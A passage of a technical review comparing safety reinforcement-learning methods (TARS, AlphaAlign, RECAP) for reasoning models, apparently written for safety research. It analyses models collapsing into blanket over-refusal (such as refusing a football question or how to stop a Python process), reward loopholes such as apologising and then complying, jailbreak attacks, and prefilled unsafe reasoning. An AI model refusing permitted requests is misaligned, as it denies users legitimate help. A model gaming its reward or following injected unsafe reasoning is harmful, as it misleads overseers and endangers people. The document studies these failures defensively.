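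Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. They treat each response as following one of a finite number of paths $r$, and assume that each path has a fixed chance of success $g(r)$ and a fixed chance of being safe $s(r)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The average safety then changes by

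$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(r),\,w(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[w(r)]},$$

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If successful paths tend to be less safe, safety falls.

The conclusion therefore follows almost entirely from the assumption of independence. Cho and colleagues also give an upper bound on the change in safety when independence fails, but it is often too loose to help. They used a $\beta$ of 0.001 or less, so the best policy keeps almost only the most successful paths. If each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the starting model succeeds with probability $p$, their bound becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. For a problem the model solves 13 per cent of the time, that is about 2.6, but safety is a probability and can never change by more than 1.

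A more serious gap is that the theory treats each prompt separately. The training prompts are mathematics problems, but the concern is how the model responds to harmful requests, which never appear in training. Training changes those responses because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the theory leaves this out.

### What is left for the reward

The reward seems to help preserve reasoning mainly by selecting which responses the model learns from. 1–0 Reinforce used the reward only for this selection, and self-distillation used no reward. In ThinkSafe, even selection made little difference for the larger models, because instructing them to refuse was nearly always enough to produce responses the guard accepted. It rejected fewer than 1 per cent of those from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

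That instruction depends on someone having sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless. Many requests fit neither group, such as a medical question that deserves a partial answer, and there is no single instruction to put in front of them. A reward can still rank several responses to such a request. It may also speed up learning, as GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE on the arithmetic puzzles suggests. The reward may therefore contribute to safety training mainly by teaching the model when to refuse, which average reasoning scores do not measure.

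An experiment to isolate the reward would train four copies of one reasoning model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, with the same guard model and no steering:

- GRPO on fresh responses, with the guard's score as the reward;
- supervised training on fresh responses that the guard accepts;
- supervised training on accepted responses from the starting model, sampled once;
- supervised training on accepted responses from a different model.

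The gap between GRPO and supervised training on fresh responses would measure what the reward adds beyond selection. The other gaps would measure the value of sampling fresh responses and of using responses the model itself generated. The researchers would need to compare the copies at equal levels of safety and over-refusal, repeat each run several times, and use a different grader for the final test.

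## Two reward designs that keep the model from refusing everything

A reward can teach a model when to refuse only if telling harmful requests from harmless ones earns more than refusing everything. When every training prompt is harmful, refusing everything earns at least as much. Supervised training on such prompts also causes marked over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that STAR-1 raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's refusals on XSTest from 1.6 to 36.4 per cent, and another method, SafePath, raised them to 41.2 per cent.

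With reinforcement learning, developers can lower the reward for unnecessary refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) does this with TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which uses one grader for harmful prompts and another for the rest. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) relies mainly on a search for refusal phrases. Both groups started from ordinary chat models and taught them to reason about safety, so their results provide little evidence of how much mathematical ability a finished reasoning model would keep.

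### How the collapse happens

In early experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on harmful prompts alone, rewarding safe answers, and the model began refusing everything. The reward soon stopped rising and the responses became much shorter, whereas in mathematics responses usually get longer as a model improves.

Asked how to shoot a goal in football, the trained model gave only general remarks about teamwork and fair play. Its trace mentioned that the user might want to get better at the sport, but it also mentioned the risk of injuries and ended with the conclusion that it was "better to err on the side of caution". In a more extreme case, the trace was empty and the answer was a one-sentence refusal. This happened when some examples in an earlier round of supervised training had empty traces. According to Kim and colleagues, the model reverts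 to the shortest kind of reasoning it was trained on.

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so the model has to reason to earn the reward. But almost any response to a harmful request can earn the full safety reward, including "I'm sorry", an irrelevant remark or no text at all. The model can therefore give the same refusal to every prompt without reasoning. Once all the rollouts for a prompt earn the maximum reward, GRPO gets no signal from them that would push the model to reason again. Training can also stall or collapse for other reasons, such as a loss of token entropy.

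### The TARS recipe

TARS begins with a light supervised warm-up. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 harmful prompts, collected four DeepSeek-R1 responses to each and removed those with empty traces, which left about 3,600 examples. They did not require the responses to be safe, because the warm-up was meant to teach the model to write a reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning would later teach it when to refuse. They trained for three passes over the examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$.

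The model was still unreliable after the warm-up. One test prompt was a request for a profitable, legal interest rate on payday loans. The model gave 36 per cent as the legal maximum and then suggested charging 38.

For reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues used 2,000 prompts of three kinds:

- harmful prompts, including some that an automated search had found to be effective against the warmed-up model;
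- ordinary harmless requests from a general instruction dataset, UltraFeedback;
- ambiguous prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench, which sound harmful but are not.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts, $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 0.9 and split the rest equally between harmless and ambiguous prompts. With $\lambda = 0.3$, for example, the set had 600 harmful, 700 harmless and 700 ambiguous prompts.

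The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

$$R = \begin{cases} f \cdot s & \text{harmful prompt}\\ f \cdot h & \text{harmless or ambiguous prompt.}\end{cases}$$

The format check $f$ is 1 if the response has the markers that open and close the reasoning trace, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The safety score $s$ comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that rates text from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. If $m$ is the highest rating that the answer receives in any category, then

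$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & m < 0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The helpfulness score $h$ comes from GRM, a general reward model trained on preferences. GRM gives each answer a score $g$ that can be any number, and the formula $h = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts $g$ to a value between 0 and 1.

The table works through some responses. The prompts resemble ones in the training data, while the grader outputs are invented.

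| Prompt | Response | Grader output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: how to steal wallets | Refusal | $m = 0.03$ | 1 |
| Harmful: how to steal wallets | Several usable tips | $m = 0.85$ | 0.15 |
| Harmless: souvenirs from a local market | Good suggestions | $g = 1.5$ | 0.82 |
| Ambiguous: how to run a clearly labelled parody account | Refusal | $g = -2$ | 0.12 |
| Any of these | No marker at the end of the trace | – | 0 |

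With these numbers, a model that refuses everything earns 1 on harmful prompts and 0.12 on the rest. A model that refuses only harmful prompts also earns 1 on those, but 0.82 on the rest. The difference in average reward is $0.70\,(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.63 when a tenth of the prompts are harmful but only 0.07 when nine-tenths are. The incentive to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones therefore weakens as the share of harmful prompts grows.

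TARS keeps the reward for harmful prompts that led to the collapse, so a blank answer still earns the full safety score. It prevents the collapse by also training on other prompts, where the model has to keep reasoning to do well. Kim and colleagues expect this habit to carry over to harmful prompts because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A TARS model trained with equal shares of harmful and other prompts reasoned at length about the football question and answered it, though some of its coaching advice was poor.

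Training used eight rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Each run took 5 to 10 hours on four graphics cards.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Kim and colleagues tested the warm-up at three strengths. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model. They used the best of the eight scores as a measure of diversity, reasoning that a model with more varied responses is more likely to produce a very good one. This report adds the last column of the table, which shows the difference between the other two.

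| Warm-up | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| Learning rate $3\times10^{-5}$ (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-4}$, 6 passes | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

After reinforcement learning, the middle warm-up gave the best combination of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts, followed by the heaviest and then the lightest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the middle warm-up's greater diversity, but their numbers do not support this well. The lightest warm-up had almost the same best-of-eight score as the middle one, yet gave the worst result. The gap between best and average scores, a more direct sign of diversity, was smallest for the middle warm-up. A simpler explanation is that the middle warm-up produced the best answers to harmless prompts before reinforcement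 learning began. The experiment does show that a warm-up can be too light or too heavy.

Raising the share of harmful prompts made the models safer, but they also refused more harmless prompts and wrote shorter traces. For example, some models that Kim and colleagues trained without reasoning traces received a request for a speech calling for the destruction of modern technology. The model trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ wrote a balanced speech about technology policy instead. The models trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $0.9$ refused, although people can and do argue this position in public.

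Adding ambiguous prompts reduced unnecessary refusals without making the models less safe. The training prompts came from OR-Bench and the test prompts from XSTest, so the improvement carried over to a different set of questions.

Separating the safety and helpfulness rewards mattered less than one would expect from the recipe. Kim and colleagues also tried keeping the harmful prompts and scoring the answers instead with GRM, a preference model that also takes helpfulness into account. The results showed nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusal. Separate rewards mainly gave a wider range of outcomes, so a developer could choose a safer model by accepting more refusals.

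This is mildly reassuring about *Beyond SFT*, in which Jia and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with a general preference model and did not measure over-refusal. But such a reward does not always prevent the collapse. In *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), GRPO did poorly on safety with a reward model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless responses. The paper's explanation is that the policy exploited weaknesses in the reward model and drifted into degenerate refusals. The outcome probably depends on how reliably the reward model gives needless refusals low scores.

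### TARS compared with other training methods

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computing:

- supervised training on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, with an added supervised term;
- reinforcement learning with the same reward but no reasoning traces, either in the warm-up or afterwards.

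TARS gave the best trade-off between safety, measured on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench under four kinds of jailbreak attack, and willingness to answer, measured on XSTest's harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning traces did better than supervised training with them, which suggests the training method mattered more than the reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on models trained with supervised learning or DPO.

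The supervised models may have done badly because their learning rate, $3\times10^{-4}$, was too high. It was ten times the rate in the warm-up and six times that in the original safety-tax experiment. Kim and colleagues report that supervised training easily overfitted, as it often does at high rates. They tried keeping only the better half of the DeepSeek-R1 responses and training for longer, but kept the learning rate at $10^{-4}$ or above. They also found that the learning rate affected the result more than the choice of examples, so lower rates are an obvious thing to try.

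Results for two of the attacks, GCG and PAIR, show where the difference in safety arises. GCG requires access to the model's parameters, while PAIR needs only its answers. All figures are percentages for models trained on prompts of which half were harmful.

| Attack and measure | TARS | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses with a complete trace | 68.7 | 91.9 |
| GCG: safe answers among those | 92.8 | 82.7 |
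| PAIR: responses with a complete trace | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| PAIR: safe answers among those | 94.5 | 73.0 |

The GCG attack disrupted the format of almost a third of the TARS model's responses, but 83.8 per cent of those were still safe. Of the supervised model's responses with a broken format, 78.9 per cent were safe. Combining the figures gives an overall rate of safe responses under GCG of about 90 per cent for TARS and 82 per cent for supervised training.

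Some of these "safe" responses contain harmful text. In one, the model wrote instructions for disabling the tracker on a rental scooter in place of its reasoning, then refused in its answer. When the reasoning trace is complete, Kim and colleagues score only the text after it, so this response counts as a successful defence. The response also shows that the model's refusals do not depend entirely on the preceding reasoning.

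TARS also gave a better trade-off than some larger models. It beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and slightly beat a Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. A Mistral model with the same defence produced gibberish instead of refusing, and this affected harmless requests too.

### Does TARS reason more about difficult requests?

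Kim and colleagues argue that TARS models adapt the amount of reasoning to the request. On Sorry-Bench, a set of prompts sorted by type of harm, the average trace had 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that the model may not be qualified to give. They interpret the longer traces as extra reasoning about less clear-cut cases. But the answers also grew from 165 to 609 tokens, so the extra reasoning may have gone into planning a longer answer rather than deciding whether to answer.

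Kim and colleagues also projected the models' internal representations of attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts onto a plane and measured the width of the gap between the two groups. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project website lists the widths as 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for supervised training and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without traces. They suggest that better separation helps to explain the better trade-off.

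However, reinforcement learning without traces had the narrowest gap and still gave a better trade-off than supervised training. Attack prompts also differ from ordinary questions in ways other than harmfulness, so a wide gap may partly reflect how unusual the prompts look.

The TARS model outscored the supervised and DPO models on GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. It scored above the original chat model on GPQA and MATH-500 but slightly below it on MMLU-Pro. None of the models scored very well, since none had trained on mathematics or science. These tests show that TARS did not damage a small chat model, but a strong reasoning model has much more ability to lose.

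### AlphaAlign: a label and a list of phrases

AlphaAlign has no warm-up and uses no example traces. The model receives a fixed instruction to assess the question's safety before answering. If the question is unsafe, the answer should be a set phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Every training prompt is labeled harmful or harmless.

The safety part of the reward uses two automatic checks. The format check $F$ is 1 if the response contains a reasoning section followed by an answer section. The refusal check $C$ is 1 if the answer contains a phrase from a short list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". With weights $w_F$ and $w_C$, the safety reward is

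$$R_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} w_F F + w_C C & \text{harmful prompt}\\ w_F F - w_C C & \text{harmless prompt.}\end{cases}$$

A refusal therefore earns $w_C$ if the prompt is harmful and costs the same amount if it is harmless.

Harmless prompts can earn an additional reward for helpfulness. A reward model scores all the rollouts for the prompt, and the trainer normalises the scores within the group, as in GRPO. If $\tilde r_i$ is the result for rollout $i$, the bonus is

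$$R_{\text{help}} = \begin{cases} \max(\tilde r_i,\,0) & \text{if the answer is not a refusal}\\ 0 & \text{if it is.}\end{cases}$$

The two parts add up to the total reward, which goes into PPO with a separate value model.

Suppose the prompt is "How to burn calories effectively?" and the model writes four well-formatted rollouts. If both weights are 1 and the reward model's scores are 4, 2, 0 and −2, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

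| Rollout | Raw score | Normalised | Safety reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 4 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| Adequate answer | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Vague answer | 0 | −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | −2 | −1.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off at zero ensures that any answer in the correct format receives a higher reward than any refusal. Suppose the reward model's scores for the vague answer and a polite refusal had been swapped, so that the refusal scored higher. Without the cut-off, the vague answer would have received $1 - 1.34 = -0.34$, less than the refusal's 0. The cut-off replaces the $-1.34$ with 0, so the vague answer still receives 1.

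Normalising also limits the bonus, however high the reward model's score. With the eight rollouts used in training, no response can be more than $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ standard deviations above the average.

The same weights show why this reward discourages blanket refusal. If normalised scores follow a bell curve, the average bonus is about 0.4. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and all responses in the correct format, the average rewards are:

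| Behaviour | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Answers everything | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

### Which part of the reward prevents the collapse?

Zhang and colleagues trained one model, AlphaAlign-Zero, with the safety reward alone, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had no instruction training. During training, attacks succeeded less often and the model refused fewer harmless prompts. The penalty for refusing harmless prompts therefore seems to be enough to prevent blanket refusal, even without a helpfulness score.

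When Zhang and colleagues removed the helpfulness bonus from the full method, the model remained safe but its general abilities declined. This makes sense because the refusal check treats all answers without a listed phrase the same, whether they are excellent, useless or blank.

### Safety and over-refusal with AlphaAlign

The full method used about 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 general requests from the Dolly dataset, and XSTest. Because XSTest was in the training data, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless prompts from CoCoNot instead. The table's middle columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. WildGuardTest contains ready-made harmful and jailbreak prompts, while the PAIR and GCG columns cover attacks on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

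| Model | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 | 88.9 |
| With circuit breakers | 14.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 87.3 |
| With AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 88.9 |
| With circuit breakers | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 93.1 |
| With AlphaAlign | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 96.3 |
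| With circuit breakers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 98.9 |
| With AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.1 |

AlphaAlign made all three models much safer. On the largest, the PAIR attack succeeded on only one of the 520 requests. AlphaAlign also did better on harmless prompts than SCoT, a supervised method that teaches safety reasoning. After SCoT training, the two smaller models answered only 75 and 77 per cent of these prompts.

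The results for over-refusal are less consistent than those for safety. AlphaAlign increased the share of harmless prompts that the two smaller models answered but reduced it for the largest. Circuit breakers did better than AlphaAlign on two of the three models. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 379 prompts, so each change from the original model would be only 9 to 12 prompts.

The safety figures call for some caution for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether an attack had succeeded with the same kind of phrase search that supplied the training reward, and used a guard model only afterwards. An answer that apologised and then complied could therefore pass both in training and in the test. They also describe the PAIR and GCG prompts as new benchmarks built from AdvBench. If they reused one set of attack prompts for all versions of a model, the figures would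 overstate the trained version's resistance to an attacker who adapts to it. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, ran three of their four attacks directly against each model.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that AlphaAlign produces "deep alignment". Their evidence is that words such as "illegal" become more likely near the start of a response to a jailbreak, while words such as "here" become less likely. But the AlphaAlign model has learned to start with a safety assessment, while the ordinary chat model they compare it with starts directly with its answer. Words about safety would therefore appear early even if the assessment had no influence on whether the model refused.

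### The effect on other abilities

The changes in general ability, in percentage points, were:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.1 | +6.7 | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −2.1 | +10.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −1.6 | +7.9 | +2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AlphaAlign improves mathematical reasoning, but the Llama model lost 8.3 points. On the standard GSM8K test of 1,319 problems, that is about 110 more wrong answers, far too many to be due to chance. The researchers do not explain the loss. The harmless training prompts were mostly general requests, and the reward model scored answers on overall helpfulness, so the training may have done little to preserve arithmetic ability.

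The gains on AlpacaEval are easier to explain, because the helpfulness bonus rewarded much the same qualities as the test does. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the answers of the trained and original models, and 50 per cent means a tie. GSM8K is an easy test for current reasoning models, so even the two improvements on it don't show how the models would do on difficult mathematics.

### What each reward needs and how a model could exploit it

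AlphaAlign-Zero needs only a binary label for each prompt, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaAlign. The full method also needs a reward model trained on preference data.

| | TARS | AlphaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Example traces | About 3,600 from DeepSeek-R1 | None |
| Prompt labels | Harmful or not | Harmful or not |
| Safety check | Moderation service | List of phrases |
| Helpfulness check | Reward model | Reward model |
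| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO, with a value model |
| Largest model tested | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |

The safety checks in TARS and AlphaAlign reward different behaviour. One prompt in the TARS warm-up data asks how to beat up someone bigger and stronger, and the example answer begins to discuss how to handle a conflict with them. TARS gives this advice the full safety reward if it is harmless, but AlphaAlign gives it none because it contains no refusal phrase. A model trained with AlphaAlign therefore learns to answer every such prompt with a bare refusal, even where a warning or safer advice would help the user more.

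On harmful prompts, TARS rewards a blank or irrelevant answer as much as a thoughtful refusal. A model could also earn a high reward for harmful content that the moderation service fails to recognise. On the other prompts, it could learn whatever habits GRM scores too highly.

AlphaAlign's phrase list can mistake an answer for a refusal or miss a real refusal. A response to a harmless request for a letter of apology could be penalized because the letter contains "I'm sorry". A model could also avoid the penalty for an unnecessary refusal by using words that are not on the list, although it would probably still miss the helpfulness bonus. An answer to a harmful request could open with an apology, continue with instructions and earn the full reward. The model has no incentive to do this, since a plain refusal earns just as much, but the reward would not correct it if it did.

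Both methods also depend on the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that wrong labels could teach a model to comply with harmful requests. One of their own examples, a request for humorous ways to cheat in an exaggerated contest at a fictional school, is hard to label. The SCoT model responded with jokes, such as sending the answers by paper plane, while the AlphaAlign model refused. Zhang and colleagues present the refusal as a success because the prompt has the label "unsafe", but other people might call it over-refusal, and a binary label cannot represent that disagreement.

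### Why the trace goes unscored

Apart from a format check, both designs reward only the answer, so the trace changes only through that reward. Zhang and colleagues hope that a model will learn to reason well about safety because good reasoning leads to better answers. They also want to avoid imposing a written policy or a particular style of reasoning. Scoring the trace would also be difficult in practice, because a moderation service might penalise the model for describing the danger that leads it to refuse.

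*AlphaAlign* claims "explicitly justified refusals" in its abstract, but its reward doesn't check the justification. The format check accepts even an empty reasoning section. TARS has the same gap, and empty reasoning traces did appear in the early experiments. Kim and colleagues prevented this by removing empty traces from the warm-up data and adding prompts that require some thought.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses this freedom by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model explore harmful ideas in its trace before it gives a safe answer. Its traces were about as relevant to the prompt as those of a TARS model, and a grader could always tell which of ten prompts a trace belonged to. The reasoning is therefore specific to the prompt, but users who can read the trace would see the harmful ideas. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning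 Models* (2026) warns that rewards for safe final answers may leave unsafe reasoning in place, and *SAVeR²* finds that standard reinforcement learning with a single score is inadequate for making traces safe. Both add rewards for the reasoning itself.

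## Training the model to recover from flawed reasoning

TARS and AlphaAlign score only the answer, not the reasoning trace, and the model always begins the trace itself. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues at Meta (2025) also score only the answer, but they start some rollouts with bad reasoning that the model has to abandon to earn the reward. They call the method RECAP, short for robust safety alignment via counter-aligned prefilling, where prefilling means supplying the beginning of a trace for the model to continue.

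### Models tend to follow the reasoning they are given

Peng and colleagues first tested how safely models answer when they continue another model's reasoning. They had larger models continue from the first 200 words of the traces that the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote for StrongReject. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2 to 35.1 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 67.8 to 47.6 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

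Better reasoning made the smallest model's answers safer. When it continued traces from the largest model, its share of safe answers rose from 14.0 to 51.1 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two percentage points. The average relative increase across four models was 91.7 per cent, but most of this came from the smallest model. Qwen3-4B gave about 95 per cent safe answers by itself but only 84.4 per cent when it continued the largest DeepSeek model's traces, since its own reasoning was safer.

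The same thing happened outside safety, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The largest model's score fell from 89.8 to 82.8 per cent when it started from the smallest model's reasoning, and the smallest model's score rose from 77.8 to 91.2 per cent when it started from the largest model's. The rise is less surprising, because the largest model's reasoning may already have contained much of the solution.

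This weakness matters in practice because anyone running an open model can write the start of its reasoning trace, and some commercial services allow this too. Peng and colleagues attribute it to ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers but gives the model little practice at abandoning bad reasoning.

### How RECAP works

RECAP needs two kinds of flawed prefix. For each harmful prompt, Peng and colleagues generated five reasoning traces with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which has weak safeguards. They kept one that a guard model classified as unsafe or, if there was none, the one it rated least likely to be safe. For harmless prompts they needed over-cautious reasoning, so they fine-tuned the same model on STAR-1's harmful requests until it refused too much. They cut all the prefixes to 500 words and prepared them before reinforcement learning began.

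One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The prefix describes the question as unsafe and states that the model will refuse. A model trained without prefixes continued from there and refused. The RECAP model never stated that the prefix was wrong, but it went on to propose "alternative solutions", which were the normal ways of stopping the program.

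The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits increases in probability less tightly than decreases and drops prompts on which all the rollouts fail or all do well. Let $\ell$ be the number of tokens in the prefix, or 0 if there is none. The objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RECAP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(|y_i|-\ell)}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\big)\right].$$

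The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the same as in GRPO, and there is no KL penalty. The inner sum starts at $\ell+1$, so training changes the probabilities only of tokens that the model wrote.

Without this mask, a rollout that recovered and earned a positive advantage would also make its unsafe prefix more likely. All 16 rollouts in a group share the prefix and their advantages add up to zero, so this effect would partly cancel, but not fully once clipping takes effect. The prefix would also count towards the total length in the denominator, which would shrink the update for the tokens after it.

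Prefixes of unsafe reasoning may help partly by making easy prompts hard again. After plain DAPO, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 96.8 per cent of StrongReject prompts safely, but only 79.2 per cent when its trace began with unsafe reasoning. A group of 16 rollouts gives no training signal if all of them are safe. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, this would happen for about 60 per cent of the ordinary prompts but only 2 per cent of the prefixed ones. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the difference would be smaller, but prefixes should still produce more groups that give a training signal.

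Peng and colleagues also prove that RECAP earns a higher reward than DAPO, but they assume that RECAP does about as well as DAPO on ordinary prompts and that DAPO improves little on prefixed ones, which is close to assuming the result. The guaranteed advantage is proportional to the share of test prompts with a prefix, so it disappears when there are none. Only experiments can show whether RECAP has an advantage on ordinary prompts.

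### Joint training on safety and mathematics

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the prompts in the first two groups had flawed prefixes, but none of the mathematics problems did. IBM's Granite Guardian scored the safety of answers on a continuous scale, a Llama model gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for answering harmless requests, and correct mathematics answers earned a reward.

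The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The AIME column counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Training | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest, answered | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| Supervised | 73.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
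| RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 70.0 |

Plain DAPO made the model much safer on direct requests but reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 90.4 to 78.0 per cent. RECAP raised that share slightly, to 91.9 per cent, and was also much safer against jailbreaks. The jailbreak result held for the 14-billion-parameter model, where RECAP scored 91.7 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 77.6 per cent for DAPO. Three human annotators rated 250 responses and judged 92.8 per cent safe for RECAP and 82.0 per cent safe for DAPO.

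The over-refusal result is less certain, because DAPO's score varied a lot between experiments. With GRPO in place of DAPO, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 80.0 per cent of the XSTest prompts. With DAPO and a simple safe-or-unsafe reward it answered 89.2 per cent, and it answered 90.4 per cent after training without mathematics prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model's score did not fall. The fall to 78.0 per cent is therefore not typical of reinforcement learning with a safety reward. RECAP's score varied less, at 92.0 per cent with GRPO and 95.2 per cent with the safe-or-unsafe reward.

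That simpler reward lowered the RECAP model's score on WildJailbreak to 82.2 per cent, from 88.8 per cent with the continuous reward. A continuous reward can still distinguish between two answers that a guard model would call safe, which may push the model towards greater caution.

### How many prefixes, how long, and from where

Peng and colleagues varied the prefixes in separate runs that used only safety and over-refusal prompts, and they added prefixes only to the harmful prompts. Fortress, in the table, is a set of expert-written prompts, some of them harmless, about security risks. All figures are percentages.

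| Harmful prompts with a prefix | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest, answered | Fortress, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| 25 | 67.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| 50 | 79.3 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| 75 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 80.4 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

The researchers chose to add a prefix to 50 per cent of harmful prompts as the best compromise. A developer who cared most about jailbreaks might prefer 75 per cent, which was clearly safer but scored less than a point lower on XSTest and about four points lower on Fortress. When every harmful prompt had a prefix, safety fell again, probably because training no longer included harmful requests for which the model had to begin the trace itself.

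Lengthening the prefix from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.9 to 83.7 per cent. At 700 words the score fell to 80.6 per cent, and the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 91.2 to 86.8 per cent. Peng and colleagues conclude that very long prefixes reduce both safety and helpfulness, although the safety score on Fortress was highest at 700 words.

The content of the prefix made the largest difference. Training on one set of harmful prompts gave 89.5 per cent safe answers on WildJailbreak with unsafe prefixes, 63.4 per cent without prefixes and 33.9 per cent with safe prefixes from STAR-1. A safe opening makes refusal easy, so the model can earn the reward without learning to recognise danger for itself. In supervised training, by contrast, the same STAR-1 traces work well because the model learns to write them.

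### Do the mathematics prompts preserve the mathematics?

Three fifths of the prompts in the main experiment were mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, so the good mathematics scores could reflect practice. Training with DAPO included the same practice, and RECAP still scored slightly higher. Averaged over three random seeds, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.3 per cent on MATH-500 with RECAP and 83.1 with DAPO, a difference of about six problems. In their introduction, Peng and colleagues credit the prefixes for RECAP's lead, but in an appendix they say they do not claim a direct causal mechanism. Their runs without mathematics prompts could have helped to identify the cause, but they report no mathematics scores for those runs.

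Better evidence comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, some of whom also worked on AlphaAlign. They rebuilt RECAP and trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, with no mathematics. One of them was the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test and training mix | Before | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, with mathematics (Peng and colleagues) | 81.1 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
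| MATH-500, without (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2024, any of 16 attempts, with mathematics (Peng and colleagues) | 71.1 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| AIME 2024, any of 16 attempts, without (Zhang and colleagues) | 76.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 |

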